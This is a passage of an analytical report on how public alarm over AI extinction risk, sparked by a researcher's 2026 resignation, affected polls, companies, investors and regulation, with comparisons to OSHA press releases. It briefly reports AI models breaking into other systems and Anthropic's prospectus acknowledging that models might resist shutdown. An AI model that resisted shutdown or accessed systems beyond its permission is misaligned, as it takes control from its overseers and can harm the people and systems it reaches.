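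Coxon also had public support from people who still worked at the company, which the earlier leavers lacked. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Two other Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon's account. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

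Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) judged that Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". That is plausible, because a company can dismiss a new recruit who leaves after four months as ill-informed, but can't easily do the same to the person in charge of the relevant research. Coxon had also left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to call the post a stunt to raise the company's value. Some people still called Hubinger's reply fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The endorsements were also partly a result of the post's success, since colleagues are more likely to comment on a post that is already being widely discussed.

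### Cascades

A warning can also spread through what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This process works equally well for true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right or that Sharma was wrong.

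A related idea is the information cascade, in which the first few readers can determine whether a warning spreads. Suppose a warning is true. Readers start out undecided, and each has a private hunch that is right two times in three. They see the post one after another, along with what earlier readers did, and either share it or ignore it. If the first two share it, a third reader who doubts it will share it anyway, because two hunches in favour outweigh one against. Every later reader faces the same choice, so they all share it whatever they privately think. If the first two ignore it, everyone else ignores it for the same reason.

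When a warning is true, the chance that the first two readers both share the post is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and the chance that both ignore it is 1/9. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two readers start afresh. A true warning therefore spreads to everyone four times in five and otherwise disappears, while a false warning spreads one time in five.

On this account, part of the difference between Sharma and Coxon may be luck, such as who happened to be online or which posts X's algorithm promoted. But a cascade can explain any outcome after the event. Researchers would need many similar warnings to test the idea, and there have been only a handful.

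Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially because the incidents, the anger over data centres and the endorsements coincided in September 2026. The incidents and the endorsements fit the timing best, but a future whistleblower could not easily arrange either.

### Was the attention organised?

David Sacks, a technology investor who spent a year as President Trump's AI czar and still advises him, co-hosts the podcast *All-In*. Basu (2026) reported in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that the show's hosts spent much of an episode portraying the reaction to Coxon as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

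The newsletter Amuse on X, which sides with Sacks, sets out the case in detail. It argues that somebody must have briefed the Wall Street Journal, because the paper put its story online about 18 minutes before Coxon posted. Within 15 minutes, people from Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project, which all work on AI policy or risk, had shared the post. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had recommended grants to Encode AI and the AI Futures Project. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI a few days earlier, and Sanders cited Coxon in support of it the next morning.

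Common Dreams, a progressive news site not allied with Sacks, confirms that the two politicians had announced their plans the week before. The minute-by-minute timings come from Sacks's side. If they are right, they show that Coxon or someone close to him prepared the announcement, but people often brief a newspaper before making news. According to the newsletter itself, no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post.

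Coxon's own account is more in doubt. In a Washington Post article quoted by the blogger Althouse in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* (2026), he denied working with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. The Post also said there was "little evidence" for the claims that he was a plant. But *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a critical account from the conservative site RedState, reports that he told the newspaper he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

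The technology publication Pirate Wires then obtained an email in which a communications firm tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September. Two people familiar with the matter said the firm was working with him, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development. Coxon had told Fox News that he had not worked with third parties. If Pirate Wires' sources are right, that was false or at least misleading. But the firm sent the email the day after the post, which was already spreading very fast, so the email doesn't show that the firm started the story, though it is evidence that the firm helped to keep it going.

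Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that no astroturf campaign (one that fakes grassroots support) could produce 100 million views in a day. If one could, the AI industry would have a better image, because its supporters have been paying for influence too. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat, on behalf of a group linked to an industry-funded political committee. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* connected the committee to fake accounts that mocked its opponents. Safety campaigners also pay for publicity. By April 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 projects to make AI safety content (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

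Obsolete's argument shows that money can't buy this much attention, but it doesn't show that the early push was irrelevant. In the cascade example, the first two readers determine what everyone else does, so a few friendly accounts could matter a great deal. Yet safety campaigners were already active when Sharma resigned in February, and that warning spread much less. Unless they worked much harder to promote Coxon's warning, organisation alone doesn't explain the difference.

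None of this settles whether the warning was sincere or correct. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon belonged to an organised movement before joining either company and chose the moment to speak, but accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. The dispute may still have affected how people received the warning. Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax", and Basu reports that some people at the AI companies worry that safety warnings will come to sound like opposition to the president.

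### Did concern rise?

Two series of polls compare opinion before and after 8 September. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, 39 per cent thought AI was affecting society for the worse, compared with 36 per cent a month earlier. No previous poll in the series, which began in March, had found a larger share. But each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the difference between them has a margin of about 4, so the 3-point rise could be due to chance.

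In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53 per cent of respondents said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The March poll found that a growing number of people held this view, so Americans were turning against AI well before Coxon resigned.

The September poll also found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A single poll can't show whether that share had changed, and surveys had found widespread fear a year earlier. In October 2025, 53 per cent of 1,770 adults told Yahoo and YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

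Small changes in a poll's wording can make a trend appear where there may be none. Politico's poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September led to headlines that 63 per cent thought AI could destroy humanity, as in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That figure includes 26 per cent who saw only a "moderate" risk, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The other 37 per cent called the risk significant or thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Someone who sees a moderate risk need not think the outcome likely, so this poll and the 2025 one, which found 53 per cent, measured different things.

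Pollsters have asked about the speed of AI development since at least 2023, when the think tank AI Policy Institute commissioned a survey of 1,001 Americans, described in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Later figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from YouGov (2026) and from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

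| Date | Pollster | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | AI Policy Institute/YouGov | Want to slow AI development | 72% |
| 17–23 February 2026 | Pew | Advancing too quickly | 63% |
| 9–11 May 2026 | YouGov | Moving too fast | 71% |
| Released 8 October 2026 | AP-NORC | Developing too fast | 64% |

The polls asked different questions, and Pew recorded 16 per cent of respondents as not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC results chose one of three definite answers. The figures are too rough to rule out a small rise in September, but they show no sign of a large one. If an availability cascade had changed what the public believed as well as what it talked about, the polls should have shown a larger change.

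Opinion may have shifted within the parties instead. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. Because different pollsters can get different results, this is only weak evidence that the issue became more partisan. In Politico's poll, left-leaning and right-leaning respondents were closer on the danger than on what to do about it. In each group, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58 per cent of those on the left wanted a pause, compared with 44 per cent on the right.

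Concern has grown over longer periods. In December 2025, 63 per cent of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. Both changes were slow and came before Coxon's post. It is harder to tell whether the post had a lasting effect, because Reuters/Ipsos's comparison ends in September, less than two weeks after it. A small rise that fades by winter would look the same then as one that lasts.

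### How much AI matters to people

People can be worried about AI and still care more about other things. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also gave high importance to the environment and economic growth. Respondents could call everything important, so the answers don't show whether they would put AI ahead of prices, health care or immigration when they vote. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI more negatively on balance than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, but that result doesn't show how high a priority AI is for them.

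Warnings that AI could cause human extinction compete for attention with more familiar worries about AI. Transformer lists job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the public's larger concerns. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so by themselves. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it, partly because they thought the United States had to compete with China.

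The clearest public action before September was also about a more local concern: in July, people across the United States protested against data centres, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. People have more easily kept using AI in everyday life while fearing extinction. In the 2025 Yahoo survey, most people thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

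## How public concern becomes a cost to a company

Public concern costs a developer money when customers leave, governments impose requirements or investors ask for better terms. The cost may fall on the careless company, the whole industry, or even the company that spoke most openly about the danger.

### A game of users, journalists and developers

Customers can punish carelessness only if somebody tells them about it. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game with four kinds of player. Developers make a safe product or an unsafe one. Commentators, who include journalists and other opinion leaders, either investigate the developers or guess. Users either follow the commentators' recommendations or never adopt the product. Regulators either pay to enforce safety rules or do nothing. Within each group, players tend to copy whoever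 earns more.

An investigation costs a commentator *i* and always uncovers the truth. A guess costs nothing but is wrong with probability *w*. A correct recommendation improves the commentator's reputation by *g*, and a wrong one damages it by *d*. If users are listening, an investigator earns *g* − *i*, while a guesser earns (1 − *w*) × *g* − *w* × *d* on average. Investigating is therefore the better choice if

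*i* < *w* × (*g* + *d*).

A developer earns *m* when users adopt its product and pays an extra *c* to make the product safe. If commentators investigate, a safe developer earns *m* − *c* and an unsafe one sells nothing. Safety then pays if

*c* < *m*.

When both conditions hold, safe development is stable even if regulators do nothing. Balabanova and colleagues mostly set *m* at 4 and *c* at 0.5, and let guesses be wrong half the time. Without a regulator, a developer then earns:

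| | Commentators investigate | Commentators guess |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe developer | 0 | 2 |

Inaccurate coverage weakens a developer's incentive to invest in safety. If the coverage is no better than a guess, an unsafe product is as likely as a safe one to be reported as safe, so the developer might as well save the money it would spend on safety.

Good coverage depends on how much effort an investigation takes. Suppose a commentator suffers a penalty of 1 for a wrong recommendation. If an investigation takes effort equal to 0.5 on the same scale, it is worthwhile as long as being right brings any benefit. If it takes 5, the benefit of being right has to exceed 9. Good coverage also depends on how many users follow the recommendations. When an investigation takes 0.5 and being right is worth 1, investigating is worthwhile only if more than half of users follow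 them.

Anyone can check whether a chatbot gives absurd advice. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how a post went viral in May 2024 because Google's AI had suggested glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and how Google improved the feature after the backlash. But finding out whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon takes access and expertise that few newsrooms have.

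Correia da Fonseca and colleagues removed the regulators from the game and let investigations go wrong. If every user relies on a source that is right with probability *q*, a safe developer earns *q* × *m* − *c* and an unsafe one earns (1 − *q*) × *m*. Safety pays if

*c* < (2*q* − 1) × *m*.

To a company, safety is worth up to 80 per cent of the sales at stake if users' media source is right nine times in ten, but only up to 20 per cent if it is right six times in ten. In the simulations, where some users don't consult reliable media, the limit for the more accurate source was just over 60 per cent.

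The same simulations often cycled. Once most products were safe, users stopped paying for reliable reporting and adopted everything. Careless developers then did well until users had reason to consult the media again. Other runs ended with no safe products and no users, an outcome reached from 38.6 per cent of more than a million starting points. If real customers behave like this, a single scandal will not keep a developer careful for long.

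Both models assume that a developer is blamed only for its own carelessness, because only the careless developer loses sales. They also leave out the race between developers, so a safe developer pays for its care but never falls behind a faster rival. In both, the harm falls on the user, who therefore has a strong reason to avoid it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover harm to society as a whole, which is the subject of most warnings about frontier AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on AI and collective behaviour, still lists the effect of scandals on developers' incentives as a question for future work.

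### Users who left ChatGPT over a Pentagon contract

The clearest case of customers punishing a frontier developer was over a Pentagon contract and had little to do with safety spending. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, and on Friday 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a deal to replace it in classified systems. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the contract was worth up to $200 million and that some users called for a boycott.

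The next day, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent, according to the app-data company Sensor Tower (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 per cent. Claude became the most popular iPhone app that Saturday and the most downloaded app across all US phones on Monday.

These percentages are so large partly because few people delete an app on an ordinary day. From 28 February to 3 March, deletions of ChatGPT averaged three times their rate over the previous 30 days. Sensor Tower's percentages don't give the underlying number, but if, for example, 1 user in 2,000 normally deletes the app each day, 0.6 per cent of users would have left over those four days instead of 0.2 per cent. A loss of that size would embarrass a company without threatening its business, and some of those users may have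 come back. Some people who downloaded Claude were merely curious about an app in the news.

Even so, OpenAI bore the cost and Anthropic, its closest rival, gained. That required unusual conditions. OpenAI had done something public on a known date, Anthropic had just refused to do it, and users could switch between the two in a few minutes. Safety spending rarely offers such a clear contrast. In November, Sam Altman questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic fully understood each other's safety practices, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. Customers know less about those practices than he does, so they have little chance of judging which company is more careful.

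The episode is therefore good evidence that some users will switch products over a company's conduct, but much weaker evidence that they would do so over a shortened safety test or a small safety team.

Competition on product quality seems to have weakened the incentive to invest in safety. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, which thezvi considered disappointing by the company's standards. He thought Anthropic's models had temporarily fallen behind in relative quality while OpenAI's Astra was impressive, though he also noted claims that business is slower in those months. OpenAI had released Astra even though its testers could not tell whether it was safe. If thezvi is right, buyers cared more about what the model could do than about whether it was safe.

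Businesses may be more careful buyers than people who download an app. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argues that companies want models they can easily control and understand, so building safe AI has helped Anthropic commercially. Amodei has an interest in making this argument, and it covers only the kind of safety customers would pay for anyway.

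### From the alarm of 2023 to voluntary commitments

People who can't judge a product's safety can ask a government to judge it for them. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed it. No leading lab announced a pause, and Musk launched a new competitor, xAI, that July.

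In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*. Meta's leaders did not sign. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, had tweeted that most AI researchers responded to such prophecies by "face palming".

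On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test models before release, including with outside experts, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect their models from theft, make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, and develop ways to label AI-generated content. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, according to a White House announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The commitments set no budget or penalty, and several applied only to future models more powerful than any then available.

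The timing suggests that the alarm contributed to these promises, but public pressure was only part of the cause. The leaders of three frontier developers had signed the extinction statement, so they were raising the alarm as well as responding to it. ChatGPT's success would probably have drawn the government's attention without either text. Meta stayed out of the May statement but joined its competitors in making the July commitments. A government may therefore be able to influence a company that warnings have failed to persuade, at least when it asks for little.

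In October 2023, President Biden ordered AI companies to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) recounts. The requirement ended even though public concern was rising slowly in those years, so a company that expects regulation has to consider who will hold office as well as what voters think.

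In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models and a clearing house for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The administration kept the review framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked Trump in September to publish it. A secret review may still catch a dangerous model, but customers and journalists can't use it to tell a careful company from a careless one.

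### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of oversight, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
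- an internal team that checks these controls and gets problems fixed
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these

The Accord created no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord did not set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

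The first version also had no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force, the White House published a timetable, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a schedule for technical safeguards |
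| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for those safeguards and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The pledges remained voluntary and set no deadline for the audits themselves. A company could meet the December target by signing a contract with an auditor who starts work months later. It could also decide how large its internal team should be, so a developer that already employs safety staff may not need to hire anyone.

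Some evidence suggests that the signatories had the public in mind. The accord commits companies to developing AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", as quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) from The Western Journal, a conservative outlet. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. However, almost any company would say this about almost any safety agreement.

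The Accord's promise to stop models from breaking into other systems suggests that it was a response to specific incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents of this kind by then. Opinion polls barely moved in September, so a sudden rise in public concern is unlikely to explain the Accord's timing, though concern may still have made it politically useful. The companies also had a reason to prefer a voluntary agreement to a law such as the proposed ban on superintelligent AI.

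The Accord applies to careful and careless companies alike, but it differs from shared blame. A common requirement makes the less careful companies catch up, and it costs the careful company little because that company already does most of what the rule requires. In the earlier two-firm example, a rule that stopped both firms from going Fast would raise each firm's earnings from 3 to 5.

That benefit depends on enforcement, because a firm that signs the Accord and secretly goes Fast still earns 8 against a careful rival. Auditors could prevent this by exposing it, but under the four commitments they report to a committee of the company's board, not to the public.

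Governments can also make caution harder for companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025). Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit one's own business. Albergotti thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere. In November 2026, Anthropic was still fighting the government in court over the company's limits on military use of its AI (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). Both disputes put political pressure on a company that had warned about AI or restricted its use, and other developers could see this.

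### What Anthropic told investors

Investors can't easily inspect a developer's safety work either, but a company must by law tell them what could go wrong before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

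The length of Anthropic's risk list proves little, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. According to the newsletter The State of AI, however, the filing differs from Anthropic's earlier warnings. Talking about extinction had almost no downside for the company and helped it stand out, but in a prospectus the same warning is a statement to investors for which the company can be held liable.

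Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand, business and finances, according to NDTV Profit. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei's personal reputation was also among the risks. A company that markets itself as careful has more to lose from a careless act, so Anthropic's brand gives it a reason to invest in safety that a rival without such a reputation lacks. But Anthropic also warned investors about incidents at other developers, which its own good reputation can't prevent.

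The analyst Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, listed ways a safety failure could hurt shareholders: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. Liability falls mainly on the company at fault, while regulation affects every developer. Lost trust could hurt one developer or all of them, depending on whether customers blame that developer or AI agents in general.

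Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that its models might resist being shut down, and that new ones could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. thezvi read the filing as an attempt to sound like a normal company. He thought Anthropic mentioned extinction only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

Anthropic's prospectus describes staff as both a security risk and a source of control over the company. It warned that employees might leak data under pressure, and that outsiders might take jobs there under false identities. Employees hold special shares that carry votes on certain matters, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Together with the founders, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to elect a majority of its board.

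Ordinary shareholders have much less say. The founders collectively hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on normal business, however many new shares Anthropic issues. A shareholder who wants more safety work can sell or complain but can't outvote the founders. The founders can also outvote shareholders who want less safety work.

The filing's passages about rivals help explain why investors may discourage caution. According to thezvi, Anthropic said it would accept embedded evaluators even if no other company did, but presented the rest of its plan for slowing down as something the whole industry had to do. It also told investors that it would lose to competitors if it failed to use AI to build better AI. But soon after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run without waiting for rivals to do the same, so the filing did not fully reflect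 how it would act.

A long delay would still be expensive for Anthropic. It charges customers largely by use, while much of its spending on computing is fixed, and it warned that slow growth could leave it short of cash. It had about $131 billion on hand at the end of June, by thezvi's count, so it doesn't need to satisfy every worried investor this year, but it has promised to buy computing power for decades.

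### The campaign against the share sale

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The National reported that at least 80 prominent people had signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones".

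The campaigners objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause development on its own if its safety measures fell short. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the Center for AI Safety also alleged that the company had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight. Some signatories wanted AI to advance faster, and one, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded the rival developer xAI. This doesn't make the complaints wrong, but not all the signatories wanted Anthropic to be more careful.

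This was an attempt at own blame. The statement named one company and listed its conduct, and it appeared just as investors were deciding what the company was worth. Yet the sale went better than planned:

| | Original plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 |
| Shares sold | 825 million | About 980 million |

Anthropic and its existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market launch on record, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share*. Investors reportedly ordered several times as many shares as were available. The offering price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May.

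The statement appeared on the day Anthropic set the price, after investors had spent weeks studying the company, so the sale is a better test of the effect of earlier events than of the statement. Investors had read the prospectus and had more than two months to consider Coxon's warning, and they still paid 6 per cent more than the top of the original range. They might have paid more without the bad publicity, but any discount they applied didn't leave Anthropic short of money or make it change the terms to reassure them.

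Alongside the public sale, Anthropic also planned to raise about $26 billion from technology companies that profit when it grows, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. Google alone expects $111 billion from its cloud contracts with Anthropic. Investors who also sell a developer chips and computing power have little reason to ask it to train fewer models.

OpenAI may be an exception to this pattern. It had planned to go public in 2026, but Altman said it delayed the sale to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. If so, those concerns cost OpenAI early access to a great deal of capital. But a company might also postpone a sale because its accounts aren't ready or investors are nervous about the whole market, and safety would be a more flattering explanation than either.

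### When alarm attracts money

Warnings about AI may raise investment in it. A warning that a system could escape human control also implies that the system will be extraordinarily capable, and investors pay for capability. In its filing, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. It presented this cycle to investors as a competitive advantage, though it is the self-improvement that the November signatories feared.

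Warnings can also attract staff. The State of AI points out that Coxon had joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI risk whom Albergotti cites, accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried but argues that the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem. On this view, concern shifts some of the resources for building AI to the developer that talks about danger most convincingly, without reducing the total. That developer then has more money and talent for capability research too.

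Anthropic's value rose by about 55 per cent between May and November 2026, a period that included the break-ins, Coxon's resignation and the company's own warning about extinction. That fits the argument, but it doesn't show that fear drove the price. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, and a company growing that fast would attract investors regardless of public alarm. The rise in value is better evidence that alarm didn't deter investors than that it attracted them.

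Alarm may also change how much companies think winning the race is worth. A warning that convinces people that AI is powerful raises their estimates of both the prize and the danger. In Han and colleagues' race game, a larger prize makes exposure matter less, so whether the warning makes companies more careful depends on which estimate rises more.

Fear of China has a similar effect, and corresponds to greater enmity between the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If Americans come to see advanced AI as a potential weapon, they may conclude that losing the race to China is worse than running it carelessly. Many already reason this way. Competition with China was one reason so few people in September's CBS poll wanted to stop AI development altogether.

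Politicians and lobbyists use the same argument. Shortly before Trump's June order, Sacks wrote that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation and that winning the AI race meant removing bureaucratic obstacles, CGTN reported. The paid influencer campaign against Chinese AI also drew on fear of China. Neither example shows that safety warnings increased that fear, since Sacks opposed regulation long before the alarm of September, but both show that opponents of regulation have an argument ready when public concern rises. After making that argument for months, the administration still asked six companies in September to accept auditors, though it left them free to refuse.

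## What publicity has done to safety in other industries

AI companies faced several kinds of pressure at once in 2026, so we can't tell from their behaviour what publicity achieves alone. Other industries offer cleaner tests. The most useful are studies of firms that the publicity didn't name, because publicity about one AI developer is supposed to make its rivals more careful too.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

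The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers that break safety rules. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they cover. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever a fine reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who ran the agency from 2009 to 2017, called this "regulation by shaming".

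*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the threshold to measure how the releases affected other employers. A workplace with a $41,000 fine was probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 fine, but much more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA never made the threshold public, so employers couldn't aim to stay just below it. Johnson could therefore treat workplaces with fines just above and just below the threshold as if they had been randomly assigned, and compare what inspectors found over the next three years at other nearby workplaces in the same sector.

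Within 5 kilometres of a workplace whose fine was just above the threshold, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit than they did near one whose fine was just below it. But the regional offices didn't follow the rule strictly, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. The effect of a press release itself is therefore about 0.40 / 0.24, or 1.7 fewer violations. Inspectors otherwise found 2.3 on average, so this is a fall of 73 per cent. The effect was smaller over longer distances, according to the estimates Johnson published alongside the paper:

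| Distance from the named workplace | Fewer violations per inspection | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 1.68 | −73% |
| Up to 10 km | 0.84 | −36% |
| Up to 25 km | 0.81 | −37% |
| Up to 50 km | 0.66 | −30% |

The 73 per cent figure is imprecise, because the margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. But the pattern held up in several checks in the version of the paper that Johnson circulated in 2017. There was no effect at made-up thresholds, and workplaces in other sectors didn't improve at any distance. Serious accidents also became rarer near workplaces just above the real threshold, though that result was only narrowly statistically significant.

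Johnson calculated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) explains the calculation. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and violations were about 30 per cent lower. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same site by 48 per cent. With these rounded figures, the release is equivalent to 311 × 0.30 / 0.48, or about 194 inspections, close to Johnson's figure.

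The number is large mainly because many similar workplaces were nearby. A frontier developer has only about four main rivals. If each of them improved by 30 per cent, one disclosure would be worth two or three inspections by the same calculation.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with improving it. But those other things should affect workplaces on both sides of the threshold alike, which largely answers his objection. Foulke also pointed out that an employer with 100 lesser violations and a small fine would get no press release, which is a fair criticism of a policy that exposed only the employers with the largest fines.

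Johnson attributes the improvement to employers' fear of their own workers. Within 10 kilometres of the named workplace, a release cut violations by 1.77 per inspection where unions were strong and had no measurable effect where they were weak. Regions with strong unions differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the main result. Some employers may also have used the releases to learn what inspectors were looking for. Violations of the rules that the named workplace had broken fell by about 25 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for other rules.

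Customers sometimes reacted as well. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy.

### Lawsuits against a rival

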